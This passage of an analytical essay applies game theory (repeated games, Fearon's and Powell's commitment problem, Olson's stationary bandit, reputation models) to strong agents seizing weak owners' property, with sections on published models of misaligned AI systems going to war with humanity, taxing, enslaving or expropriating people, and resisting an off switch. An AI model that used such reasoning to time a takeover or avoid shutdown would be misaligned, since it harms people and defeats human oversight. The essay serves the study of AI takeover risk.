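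(number of rounds − 1) × (gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection) ≥ 2 × temptation

Both of Dal Bó's versions meet this condition at four rounds, since 3 × 30 = 90 is more than 2 × 35 = 70 or 2 × 25 = 50. But his students cooperated less and less as the end approached, which the definition does not allow for. The definition fits agents with excellent foresight even worse, because they could easily plan to defect only in the last round.

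### Language models with varied endings

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments between language models and simple programs. They told the models the probability that the game would end after any given round. With their payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium when this probability is 10% or 25%, but not when it is 75%.

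Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash followed this pattern. It cooperated in 85% of its moves when the game had a 10% chance of ending, 77% at 25% and 2% at 75%. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did not follow it, and cooperated in 88%, 87% and 96% of its moves at the same odds. In the 75% tournament, Gemini mentioned the likely end of the game in its written reasons for 146 of the 148 sampled moves on which the coders agreed, so it was probably responding to the odds. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

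Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated Dal Bó's comparison on six language models, using his first version of the points. The table shows the models' average cooperation rates beside those of his student subjects.

| Expected rounds | Students, random end | Students, known end | Models, random end | Models, known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% | 33% | 16% |
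| 2 | 27% | 10% | 38% | 21% |
| 4 | 38% | 21% | 38% | 24% |

The models also cooperated more when the end was random, but the top row suggests that much of this was a reaction to wording. A game that continues with probability 0 is the same as a game of one round. The students treated the two descriptions alike, but the models cooperated twice as often when the instructions gave a probability of continuing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated every time with that wording, and 37.5% of the time when the instructions said there would be one round.

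Three of the six models, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoned at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated between 25% and 66% of the time, depending on the ending, but o1 and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated at most 9% of the time under any ending. Backward induction recommends constant defection when the end is known, but with a 3/4 chance of continuing, cooperation would also have been an equilibrium and would have given both players higher payoffs. Despite reasoning at length, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did not reach this better equilibrium. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, identifies one way reasoning agents can miss it. Under certain conditions, agents that predict only the opponent's next move and respond to it will settle into an equilibrium of the single round. To sustain cooperation that depends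 on the value of future rounds, agents generally have to compare whole plans for the future.

Newer models differ most in the last round. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in games, including dilemmas announced to last ten rounds. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in any round. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. People typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in that round. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but cannot rule out that it does not apply backward induction to these games.

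Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate started at 87%, stayed above 54% through the ninth round and dropped to zero in the tenth. Knowing when the game would end, it behaved much as the neighbour does on the last day at the forge. This strategy works only against opponents who keep cooperating until the last round. An opponent that expected the defection in round ten would have no reason to cooperate in round nine.

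## Seizing now because power will shift later

The discussion so far has assumed that the strong agent stays strong. If the balance of force between it and the owner can change, it has a new reason to expropriate now, because it may never again have such a good chance of winning.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) starts from the fact that fighting is wasteful. Two sides that agree on the odds could divide the property accordingly without fighting, and both would end up with more. Fearon gives two main reasons why rational states fight anyway. They may hide or exaggerate their strength, and so disagree about who would win. Before the war of 1904, Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances against Russia at fifty-fifty, while Russian leaders were almost sure they would win. States may also face a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain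 that both sides would like fails because one side will later gain by breaking it.

Shared foresight would remove much of the disagreement about odds, but it does not remove the commitment problem. In Fearon's model, that problem arises between states that have no secrets and understand each other's motives perfectly. They go to war partly because they agree about how power will shift.

### A strong agent about to weaken

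Suppose a piece of property yields 1 per period, starting now. With a discount factor of 0.9, the stream is worth 10 today. The strong agent can fight the owner for it. The winner keeps the property for good, but the fight destroys a fifth of its value, leaving 8. The strong agent would win today with probability 0.8, so fighting is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to it.

The owner would like to buy peace, but the most it can hand over now is this period's yield of 1. It can promise more later, but once the strong agent has weakened, the owner will pay only enough to prevent a fight on the new odds. If the strong agent's chance of winning next period is *p*, peace is therefore worth at most

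1 + 0.9 × 8 × *p* = 1 + 7.2*p*

Peace is worth at least as much to the strong agent as the 6.4 it expects from attacking now only if *p*, its later chance of winning, is at least 0.75. If both sides know that this chance will drop to 0.4, peace is worth 3.88 and the strong agent attacks. The two agents lose jointly, because the fight reduces what they have to divide from 10 to 8.

The example assumes that the owner will capture all the later gains from avoiding a fight, much as the rising state does in Fearon's model. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asks when a fight is unavoidable however the two sides would later divide those gains. His answer is that it is unavoidable when power shifts by more, in a single period, than the amount a fight would waste. Call what each side can expect from fighting its fighting value. The condition is then

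δ × (rising side's fighting value next period) − (its fighting value now) > total value − (both sides' fighting values now)

In the example, the owner's fighting value rises from 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 to 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. The left side is 0.9 × 4.8 − 1.6 = 2.72, which exceeds the right side, 10 − 8 = 2, so no division of the later gains would prevent the attack. With these numbers, a fight is unavoidable whenever the strong agent's chance of winning is about to fall below 0.5. If it is about to fall to between 0.5 and 0.75, peace depends on how much of the later gains the owner would let the strong agent have.

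Patience makes peace harder to keep here, although it protected the crop in the farming game. With a discount factor of 0.5, the property is worth only 2, and this period's yield is half of that. Fighting is worth 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 to the strong agent, while peace is worth up to 1 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.4 = 1.32, even if the agent's chance of winning is about to fall to 0.4. An impatient agent can therefore accept a payment now and lose its advantage, but a patient one cares too much about the periods in which it will be weak to do the same.

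### From a risk to a date

Power often shifts by chance. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) covers this case by using the expected value of fighting next period in the condition. Agents who foresee every shock would use the actual value instead.

Suppose there is a 10% risk that the strong agent's chance of winning will fall from 0.8 to 0.4 next period, and otherwise it will stay at 0.8. The expected chance is 0.76, just above the 0.75 the strong agent needs to keep the peace, so without foresight it does not attack. With foresight, it attacks in the one case in ten where it sees the fall coming.

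Foresight can also prevent attacks. If the risk of a shift is 20%, the expected chance is 0.72, and a strong agent without foresight attacks at once, even though its strength would have lasted in four cases out of five. An agent with foresight attacks only in the one case in five where its strength will not last. In this example, foresight makes owners safer when the risk of a shift is above one in eight and less safe when it is below that.

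The advantage shrinks when the risk recurs. If the strong agent faces the same 10% risk every period, the fall eventually comes, after ten periods on average. Without foresight, the strong agent is taken by surprise, and the owner ends up with the better odds. With foresight, it attacks in the last period before the fall. It has no reason to attack earlier, because waiting one period can be worth 1 + 0.9 × 6.4 = 6.76, compared with 6.4 for attacking now. Unlike theft in the farming game, the attack therefore doesn't move back to the first period, but every owner eventually faces one.

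Powell analyses a model of coups with the same structure, developed by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The poor hold power and set taxes, and the rich can overthrow them without heavy losses only in an economic crisis. To buy off the rich, the poor would have to keep taxes low for several periods, but when normal times return the threat disappears and they can raise taxes again. The rich foresee this and strike during the crisis. If both sides knew how long each crisis would last, a coup would be most likely in a crisis known to end next period. A long crisis might pass without a coup, because the threat that keeps taxes low would last as well.

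Learning more about an opponent can lead to a fight even without a shift in power. Powell points out that Britain made larger and larger concessions in the 1930s while it was unsure what Hitler wanted. It went to war after becoming more confident that he wanted more than it would give.

### Who has reason to strike

The side that expects to weaken has the motive to attack, whether or not it is the stronger one. Suppose an owner would win a fight with probability 0.4 today, but its rival is rising and the owner's chance will be 0.1 next period. Fighting now is worth 3.2 to the owner. One more undisturbed period followed by the later odds is worth 1 + 0.72 = 1.72, so the weak agent attacks. (An owner whose chance is already below one in eight never does, because a single period's yield is worth more to it than the fight.)

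Such an owner may seize now even if it doesn't expect its rival ever to attack. Fearon argues that a declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, and he interprets the 1991 war over Kuwait this way. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it still would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to drive a much harder bargain.

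The rising side normally prefers to wait, since its odds are improving. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that Fearon's and Powell's models predict this, but object that Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they entered the Second World War. A rising side might also attack because it expects to be attacked, but in the example it gains nothing by attacking first.

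A peaceful division can fail if the attacker has better odds than the defender. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not help them, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate. Powell calculates that if a fight destroys a fifth of the value, no peaceful division is safe once striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Foreseeing shocks offers little protection against a surprise attack, since the attack is another agent's choice.

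Powell adds that a state may have a motive to attack even if power will not shift, because deterring a rival forever may cost more than trying to eliminate it once. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the United States had to stay ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely, "the cost would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship.

Historians disagree about how often the fear of decline has started wars. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Fearon doubts that this fear was enough to cause war even in 1914, because German leaders, who feared Russia's growing army, seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He thinks the fear made them more willing to risk a war that also had other causes.

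### Ways out

The condition depends on how much power shifts in a single period, so a slow decline can be harmless. If the strong agent's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in eight steps of 0.05, it never has reason to attack, even if both sides know the whole path from the start. But foreseeing a shift does not slow it, and an invention or a collapse can move the odds all at once.

Payments work better with foresight, because the owner can save for the critical moment. While the strong agent's chance stays at 0.8, the owner has to give up 0.64 each period to prevent a fight and keeps 0.36, so peace in this model falls far short of full respect for property. Just before a fall to 0.4, the owner would have to pay 6.4 − 2.88 = 3.52 at once, which is 2.52 more than that period's yield. Saving 0.36 for seven periods would cover the shortfall exactly, so an owner with seven periods' warning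 could buy off the attack, provided the winner of a fight could not reach the savings. Otherwise, the savings would make the fight more attractive.

The rising side can also give away some of its new strength. Fearon suggests this explains "compensation" in classical European diplomacy, where a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. The owner in the example would have to hand over enough to give the strong agent a 0.75 chance next period instead of 0.4. With foresight, both sides would know exactly how much that is. But the transfer has to happen before the shift and be hard to reverse, because a promise to disarm later has the same weakness as a promise to pay later.

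Such transfers can go wrong when the asset transferred is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, largely because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon showed that bargaining over such assets need not end in war if each small concession changes the odds of winning only slightly. An asset that cannot be divided, such as a mountain pass, is more dangerous. Powell finds that if fighting destroys a fixed share *d* of the value, handing over the asset must shift the odds by at least *d*/(1 − *d*) to make war certain. If *d* is a fifth, this threshold is again 0.25.

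An outside guarantor could solve the problem by forcing the owner to keep its promises after it becomes stronger, though agents that could bind themselves would not need one. The guarantor must be able to beat the stronger owner and must still have a reason to do so. Agents with foresight can check whether these conditions will hold at every future date. If both sides expect the guarantee to lapse in period 30, it gives no protection from then on. If the owner's strength will also jump in period 30, its rival will attack in period 29.

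Fighting is supposed to solve the commitment problem because the winner no longer depends on anyone's promises. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting does this. The example does not address the objection because it assumes that a single fight settles ownership permanently. If the loser can recover and fight again, the winner has borne the losses of a fight and still faces a rising rival, so attacking is less attractive than in the example.

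### Oil when the price is high

The best statistical evidence on the timing of seizures comes from oil. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) studied oil nationalisations around the world from 1960 to 2006. They found that governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and when political institutions were weak. Both results hold within countries over time, so they do not simply reflect lasting differences between countries.

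The three economists describe an earlier version of the data, with 73 nationalisations from 1960 to 2002, in VoxEU's *High oil prices and the return of resource nationalism*. Most happened in the 1970s, when oil prices were at historic highs. Nationalisations almost stopped when prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s, and returned when prices rose again. The economists measured prices relative to their long-run trend, and institutions by limits on the executive's power and the level of democracy.

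A government that seizes an oil field during a boom could have taxed the profits instead. Private companies usually run the fields better, so a tax that rose with the oil price would give the government its share of the boom without the loss of output. But the government would be both a party to the tax agreement and its enforcer. In Guriev, Sonin and Kolotilin's model in *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, the government cannot commit to not seizing the company, and the company cannot commit to paying high taxes.

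This is a different commitment problem from the one in the worked example. A high oil price makes the field more valuable to seize, but the government could have seized it at any price. The findings therefore support the date-by-date condition for repeated dealings at least as much as they support Powell's condition. They do suggest that governments seize property when an opportunity looks temporary, since a price far above its trend will probably fall back.

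Imitation may also explain part of the pattern. Mahdavi (2014) argues that nationalising does a government much less harm when others are doing it too, and that studies of oil often leave this out. Because oil has a world price, a wave of imitation that happened to begin in a decade of high prices would look like an effect of the price. The second wave in the 2000s makes pure coincidence less likely.

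Some seizures happen because companies lack information that foresight might provide. Stroebel and van Benthem (2013) examined 2,468 oil extraction agreements in 38 countries. They show that if companies do not know how much a particular government would lose by expropriating, even the best possible contract will sometimes end in expropriation. They also find that governments with more to lose from expropriating get contracts that protect them better against swings in the oil price, so a host country can benefit from having more to lose.

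### War between humans and AIs

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the same theory to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. He argues that they and humans would find it unusually hard to agree on the odds of a war, because nobody has fought such a war, AI abilities are difficult to measure, and each side may analyse the same evidence differently. Complete and shared foresight would remove most of these difficulties.

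Foresight would not remove the shift in power. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a large one: AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly as systems grow, and AIs may increasingly improve themselves. The last two matter most under Powell's condition because they could change the odds greatly in a short time. Powell thought that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to cause war, so Goldstein's argument depends on AI progressing much faster than a rival state's economy grows.

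While AIs are still gaining power, humans have the motive to attack because their relative power is declining. The AIs do better by waiting, unless they expect an attack and would gain by striking first. Even a hostile AI therefore has a selfish reason to leave human property alone until its odds of winning stop improving.

Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities, which would slow the shift. A cap that both sides expected to end on a known date would only postpone the problem. He also thinks that some of the most important bargains would themselves shift power. An AI that accepts an off switch is weaker in every later negotiation, and humans are weaker if they let the AI improve itself. Governments could face a similar problem with each other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems create a significant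 risk that states will go to war before one of them develops superintelligence.

Goldstein excludes AIs that are vastly stronger than humans, because they would lose almost nothing by fighting, and he compares them to people stepping on anthills. In the worked example, if an AI approaching that strength had a chance of winning that settled at 0.95, and a fight still destroyed a fifth of the value, human owners would have to give up 0.76 of every period's yield to keep the peace. As the damage from fighting fell towards zero, the share they gave up would rise towards 0.95.

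## Taking a share instead of everything

In Powell's model, owners give up part of their yield to prevent a fight. A strong agent that faces no threat of a fight may also take only part of the yield, because what it leaves behind affects how much it can take next time.

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, built a theory of government on this idea. It came to him while reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed people heavily but also fought the bandit gangs that roamed his territory. Most people there apparently preferred Feng to the gangs, even though he stole from them continuously and the gangs stole only occasionally.

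A *roving bandit* has no reason to leave anything behind, because it will not be there for the next harvest. People who expect such raids produce little. A *stationary bandit* holds a territory, keeps other thieves out, and collects from the same people each year. It therefore leaves them enough to make work worthwhile and pays for public goods that raise output. Olson compares this ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, but ranchers also slaughter their cattle, which makes the comparison less reassuring than he intends.

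The ruler's share of what its subjects produce limits how much it will do for them. A ruler that collects a third of any extra income will stop spending on public goods once another dollar of spending adds less than three dollars to the country's income.

### The most profitable share

Suppose the farmer can grow a crop of any size up to 10, and growing a crop of *x* takes effort worth *x*²/20. With secure property, it grows 10 and has a net gain of 5 after subtracting that effort. If the neighbour takes a share *t* of every crop, the farmer does best by growing 10(1 − *t*), so the neighbour collects 10*t*(1 − *t*).

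| Neighbour's share | Crop | Neighbour collects | Farmer gains after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neighbour therefore takes half. The best share depends on how quickly the farmer cuts back. If the farmer would grow the full 10 as long as it could keep 1 to eat, the neighbour would take nine-tenths.

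The neighbour could still announce a tax of half and then seize the whole crop once it is standing. If the farmer responds by never growing anything for it again, the neighbour gains (1 − *t*) of one crop and loses *t* of every later one. With a discount factor of δ, it keeps to the announced share only if

*t* ≥ 1 − δ

At a discount factor of 0.9, the share has to be at least a tenth. A neighbour that took less would gain more by seizing the whole harvest now than by continuing to collect its share. So unless the neighbour also gains from trading with the farmer, the prospect of future harvests can support a tax but can never make property fully secure.

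The farmer fares very differently under secure property, a tolerable tax and bare survival. It gains 5 with secure property and 1.25 under the most profitable tax. That tax is still expropriation, because the farmer never agreed to it. With bare survival, the farmer keeps only enough to stay alive and working.

With better information, the neighbour can replace the percentage tax with a fixed demand that leaves the farmer close to bare survival. A percentage tax discourages work because it takes part of every extra sack, while a fixed sum does not. A neighbour that knew exactly how much the field could yield and how hard the farmer found the work could demand 4.9 each season whatever the farmer grew. The farmer would grow the full 10 and gain 0.1. Foreseeing the weather gives the neighbour only part of this knowledge, but it also weakens the farmer's excuse that rain caused a poor crop.

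McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, prove that a ruling majority that earns income in the market redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would, because a tax would shrink the economy in which its members earn their living. If the majority earns a large enough fraction of market income, it redistributes nothing to itself. This incentive would not restrain a strong agent that could tax others without disturbing its own production.

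### Rulers who may not last

A ruler who might lose power has less reason to protect future harvests. If the neighbour has a discount factor of 0.9 and a one-in-five chance of being overthrown each season, next season's gains count for only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 times as much as this season's, so the smallest share it can be trusted to stick to rises from 10% to 28%.

Clague, Keefer and colleagues tested this prediction in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (1996). They could not observe how long autocrats expected to rule, so they used the number of years each had already been in power. In their data for 1948 to 1982, autocrats faced a 32% chance of a coup attempt in their first year and 20% in their second. After the sixth year, the chance was below 10% in most years. An autocrat who had already ruled for several years could therefore reasonably expect to stay in power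 longer than a new one.

They measured the security of property and contracts in several ways, including risk ratings that two firms sold to foreign investors. They also used the fraction of a country's money that people held in forms other than cash, since people who distrust contracts avoid leaving money in banks. Property and contract rights were more secure under autocrats who had ruled longer and in democracies that had lasted longer.

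Good policy might have kept these autocrats in power, rather than resulting from their staying in power. Clague and colleagues think this reverse causation biases the results against their theory, because an autocrat in danger may survive by seizing property to pay soldiers and allies.

A ruler's horizon may shorten after many years in power. Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012), in *The Dictator Effect*, propose that long-serving dictators govern worse, perhaps because they have less time left and turn from stationary bandits back into roving ones. Having an heir may help. *Property rights in dictatorships* finds that monarchies protect property relatively well, even compared with democracies, and attributes this partly to dynastic succession.

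An autocrat with perfect foresight would know when their rule will end. One who will rule for thirty years would no longer seize property in the first year out of fear of a coup, but one who will fall next year would seize it without hesitation. If the subjects also knew the date, the arrangement could unravel from the start, as in the farming game.

### An AI that wants zinc

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies this kind of reasoning to an AI that cares nothing for human welfare. The AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. Thompson asks when the AI will buy the zinc and when it will take it, using a series of models in which the humans' position is weaker each time.

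In the first model, humans can punish theft, for example by cutting off the AI's electricity. The AI would rather steal than buy, but would rather buy than be punished for stealing. It therefore buys if humans would really punish theft, which they will do only if punishing leaves them better off than putting up with the theft. The game happens once and the AI works out the humans' response by backward induction, so the result doesn't depend on future dealings or ignorance. But humans who can recover stolen zinc are not yet weak agents in the relevant sense.

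In the second model, punishment is useless but there are other equally strong AIs nearby. If the local AI takes everything, people move part of their production to a rival that takes less, and never come back. The AI can avoid this by skimming, which means taking little enough that people stay. It skims if

δ × (full seizure − takings after people leave) ≥ full seizure − skimming

With the farming game's numbers (10, 1 and 4), the AI again needs a discount factor of at least two-thirds. People do better if they can move to an AI that takes a smaller share, but landowners cannot take their land with them, and moving does not help if the AIs collude.

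Thompson's third AI has no rivals, so people cannot escape it. It is Olson's stationary bandit, and it taxes people instead of taking everything if it meets the same patience condition as before. Thompson expects such an AI to be very patient because it can back itself up and live indefinitely. He warns that giving AIs short-term goals to make them safer could backfire, since a short-sighted AI has less reason to protect next year's output.

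But a long life is not enough to make an agent patient. Suppose the AI's factories double every year. A unit of zinc today then produces as much as two units next year, so the AI's discount factor is effectively 0.5, even if it lives forever. Because that is below two-thirds, the AI would take everything. People expect this kind of fast growth from superintelligence, so Thompson's confidence on this point seems premature.

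The AI never buys anything in the second and third models because Thompson assumes it gains more from even reduced theft than from trade. People therefore keep part of their output but have no secure property.

Trade becomes possible again in the last model, which Thompson adapts from work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The AI has only one opportunity to take from humans, so it has no long-term stake in them. If they produced a lot of zinc, it would take it. They therefore produce only what they need to live on, which is not worth the trouble of stealing. The AI can get more only by paying them in advance. If trade is worth 4 to it and leaving the humans alone is worth 3, it pays as long as it values later delivery at least three-quarters as much as immediate delivery. A less patient AI leaves them alone at subsistence.

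Payment in advance is less fragile than taxation when both sides know the end date, because each deal is complete once the goods arrive. The neighbour could pay for a crop even in the last season. But people need a reason to deliver after they have been paid. Thompson says they always will, because otherwise the AI would take what little they have. His payoffs leave out the work they would avoid by defaulting, so the argument holds only if the punishment would be worse for them than the work. The payment must also be something the AI cannot take back, such as medicine that people have already used.

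The threat to stop producing fails if the AI can force people to work. Hume's "servile obedience" had the same effect. Thompson argues that a patient AI would feed and educate its slaves and treat their illnesses, to the extent that this increased their output. The slaves would survive, perhaps in reasonable health, without owning any property.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions together:

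- Humans cannot credibly punish the AI.
- They have no way to leave.
- The AI is too short-sighted to care about their future output.

All three conditions concern an AI that wants something people make. Thompson separately considers an AI that needs nothing from humans, and suggests that people could pay it to limit the damage it does. He argues that greater damage gives them a greater incentive to find a way to pay. But that incentive doesn't help people who have nothing the AI wants.

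### Trade worth more than war

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) give humans more power than Thompson does. Their AIs have goals that conflict with ours and some chance of winning a war, but no certainty of winning it without heavy losses. Each side can either ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
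|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000. A contract not to attack would not help, because the winner could destroy the courts meant to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Courts can enforce small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. Each deal is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep making deals as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a successful attack.

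Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and write that including it would generally just mean more deals. But with a discount factor of δ from one deal to the next, an endless series of deals is worth only 3/(1 − δ) today, which reaches 5,000 only when δ is at least 0.9994. This condition is easier to meet if deals happen often. An AI with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 would need trade worth about 500 a year, or 167 deals. For a given yearly discount factor, whether trade is worth more than seizure depends on how large a year's trade is relative to everything the AI could seize at once.

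A known end threatens cooperation here too, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. In their appendix, both sides cooperate throughout a game of exactly three rounds, but only because an attacker loses its earlier gains. Cooperation earns each side 4 per round, or 12 in total, while a successful attack leaves the attacker with a total of 10, whatever it has already earned. If an attacker in the last round could keep the 8 it earned in the first two, it would finish with 18 and would attack.

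Even without a known end, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. If peaceful trade is worth 10,000 to each side, a side should trade when it thinks there is at least a one-in-six chance that the other will too. If trade is worth only 5,001, it needs to be about 99.9% sure. If both sides could foresee every shock, they would know what trade was worth, but not which equilibrium they were in. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, partly to show that humans intend to trade.

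### When people produce nothing the AI wants

Salib and Goldstein accept that the argument fails if humans have nothing to offer, but think it could take much longer than people expect to reach that point. An AI might do every job better than any human and still gain by hiring humans, because its own time or equipment is more valuable elsewhere. Economists call this *comparative advantage*. In their example, an AI's goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible, and it is short of computer chips. Maintaining its own servers would use chips that could be finding primes, so it pays humans to do the maintenance.

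This works because people can live without advanced chips. If the AI is short of energy instead, it will compare the work people do with the energy it takes to keep them alive. By assumption it can do the same work with less energy, so its best course is to seize the power supply and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein add that a very capable AI might end the shortage, for example by inventing fusion power. That would help only if the AI did not then run short of something else people need.

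The farmer's field shows why comparative advantage is not enough to protect property. The farmer gains 5 a season from the field after accounting for effort, so the farmer can never pay the neighbour more than 5 a season to leave it alone. If the neighbour could cover the field with solar panels and earn 7, no tax or price would stop the neighbour from taking it. In Thompson's models, this case can't arise because the AI's later takings after a full seizure are assumed to be smaller than what it would have collected in tax. When they are larger, the AI never prefers to tax, whatever its discount factor.

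Patience can even lead the neighbour to clear the field. Suppose clearing it costs the neighbour 10 now and earns 7 a season from next season, instead of the 5 the farmer could pay. The extra 2 a season is worth 8 today at a discount factor of 0.8, so the neighbour leaves the field alone, but it is worth 18 at a discount factor of 0.9, so the neighbour clears the field.

With foresight, the neighbour would know when this change was coming. If panels will become worthwhile in season 30, that date has the same effect as the date of the flood, and taxation may break down from the start if the farmer knows it too. Payment in advance could still keep the farm going for the first 29 seasons, but the farmer loses the field either way. Foresight does protect owners whose output has fallen only temporarily, because the strong agent can see that it will recover.

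The same calculation applies to people who produce nothing. An AI gains by taking their land once the land is worth more than the AI would lose by seizing it. It might let them live if they used nothing it wanted, but in these models it has no reason to leave them any property it could use. Any selfish reason would have to come from outside the models, such as a fear that other AIs would treat it the same way.

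Owners may also be able to make seizing their property worse for the AIs. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs tried to take over, which would hurt the AIs much more than people. This threat would work even if people produced nothing, but it would protect their property only while the AIs still needed the chip factories and could not disable the system first.

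## Reputation among agents who already know each other

The models of taxation include only the strong agent and the people it takes from. In practice, others are usually watching, and the strong agent may want something from them too. Its *reputation* is the kind of agent they believe it is, for example one that keeps its promises or one that steals whenever it would gain by stealing. If robbing a weak owner changes that belief, people who lost nothing in the robbery may stop dealing with the strong agent.

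Hobbes relies on reputation in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, where he answers the "Foole", who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever he benefits, especially if he gains enough power to ignore what other people think and do. Hobbes replies that nobody can defend himself without allies. Someone who breaks an agreement shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive the people who help him, so they will accept him or keep him only by mistake. Because he "could not foresee nor reckon upon" their mistakes, breaking the agreement was unreasonable even if he gets away with it.

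Hobbes's reply to the Foole depends on limited foresight. Suppose the Foole knows on which night a storm will keep every witness indoors and wash away his tracks. He can then count on other people's ignorance, and Hobbes gives him no reason to hold back from stealing. He loses much of this advantage if everyone else foresees the storm too, because they can lock up their goods beforehand.

Hobbes's argument has a different problem if the Foole's allies make no mistakes about him. They already know that he will break an agreement as soon as he benefits from doing so, so they learn nothing when he does. Conduct can change a reputation only if others had some doubt to begin with. Hobbes's argument also gives a strong agent that needs no allies no reason to keep its agreements.

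### A one per cent chance of honesty

In 1982 the economists David Kreps, Robert Wilson, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that a small doubt about a player's motives can be enough to sustain a reputation. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson returned to Selten's chain store, which cannot deter any of its rivals because everyone knows it will give in to the last one. They added a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars. A chain that does not enjoy them then has a reason to fight anyway, because giving in once would reveal that it doesn't. In one of their examples the chance is 10%, and a rival enters only if it thinks a price war is less likely than not. With twenty rivals, the first seventeen would stay out. A weak owner could deter thieves in the same way, provided it can do them some harm.

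A strong agent can use the same kind of doubt to win trust. Suppose the armed neighbour owns the only dry barn in the valley, and each year a different farmer decides whether to store grain there. The neighbour earns 4 in fees for returning the grain or gains 10 by keeping it, and no farmer can force it to return the grain. Farmers hear how it treated earlier customers, and they store their grain if they think they have at least a 50% chance of getting it back. The neighbour is selfish, but the farmers think there is a 1% chance that it would never steal.

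Everyone also knows which year will be the last. In that year a selfish neighbour will keep the grain, so the farmer has to be at least 50% sure that the neighbour is honest. A year earlier, 25% is enough. The selfish neighbour now gains something by returning the grain, since the last farmer may then trust it. It returns the grain just often enough to leave the last farmer 50% sure of its honesty, which means that the grain comes back half the time. The same reasoning halves the requirement again for each earlier year. With *n* dealings left, farmers therefore store their grain if

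chance that the neighbour is honest ≥ 0.5ⁿ

A 1% chance is enough while seven or more dealings remain, because 0.5⁷ is about 0.008 and 0.5⁶ is about 0.016. In a series of fifty dealings, the selfish neighbour returns the grain in each of the first 43 and may keep it from the 44th onwards. It can expect a total of 182 (43 × 4 + 10), compared with 10 if it keeps the first farmer's grain. It behaves the same way if it discounts the future, provided its discount factor is at least 0.6.

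A known end made repeated dealings collapse from the first season, but here it undermines trust only in the last few years. Even a very small chance of honesty is enough if the series is long. A one-in-a-thousand chance supports trust while ten or more dealings remain, and a one-in-a-million chance does so while twenty or more remain. What the owner stands to lose matters more. If farmers had to be 90% sure of getting their grain back, because they would starve without it, a 1% chance of honesty would support trust only while at least 44 dealings remained.

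Agents in this model act honestly now so that they can profit from a later theft. *Collateral and Reputation* (2025) applies the same idea to loans, where a borrower who is willing to default may repay today to profit from defaulting on a later loan.

In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, Camerer and Weigelt (1988) had people repeatedly play an eight-round lending game. There was a small, controlled chance that the borrower's payoffs made repaying the better choice. After enough practice, borrowers without those payoffs behaved roughly as the theory predicts, repaying early on and defaulting more often towards the end, but they kept repaying for longer than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt calculate that this would be rational if lenders privately added a 17% chance that a borrower would prefer to repay. People may well bring such a belief from ordinary life,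 but agents who knew each other thoroughly would not have it.

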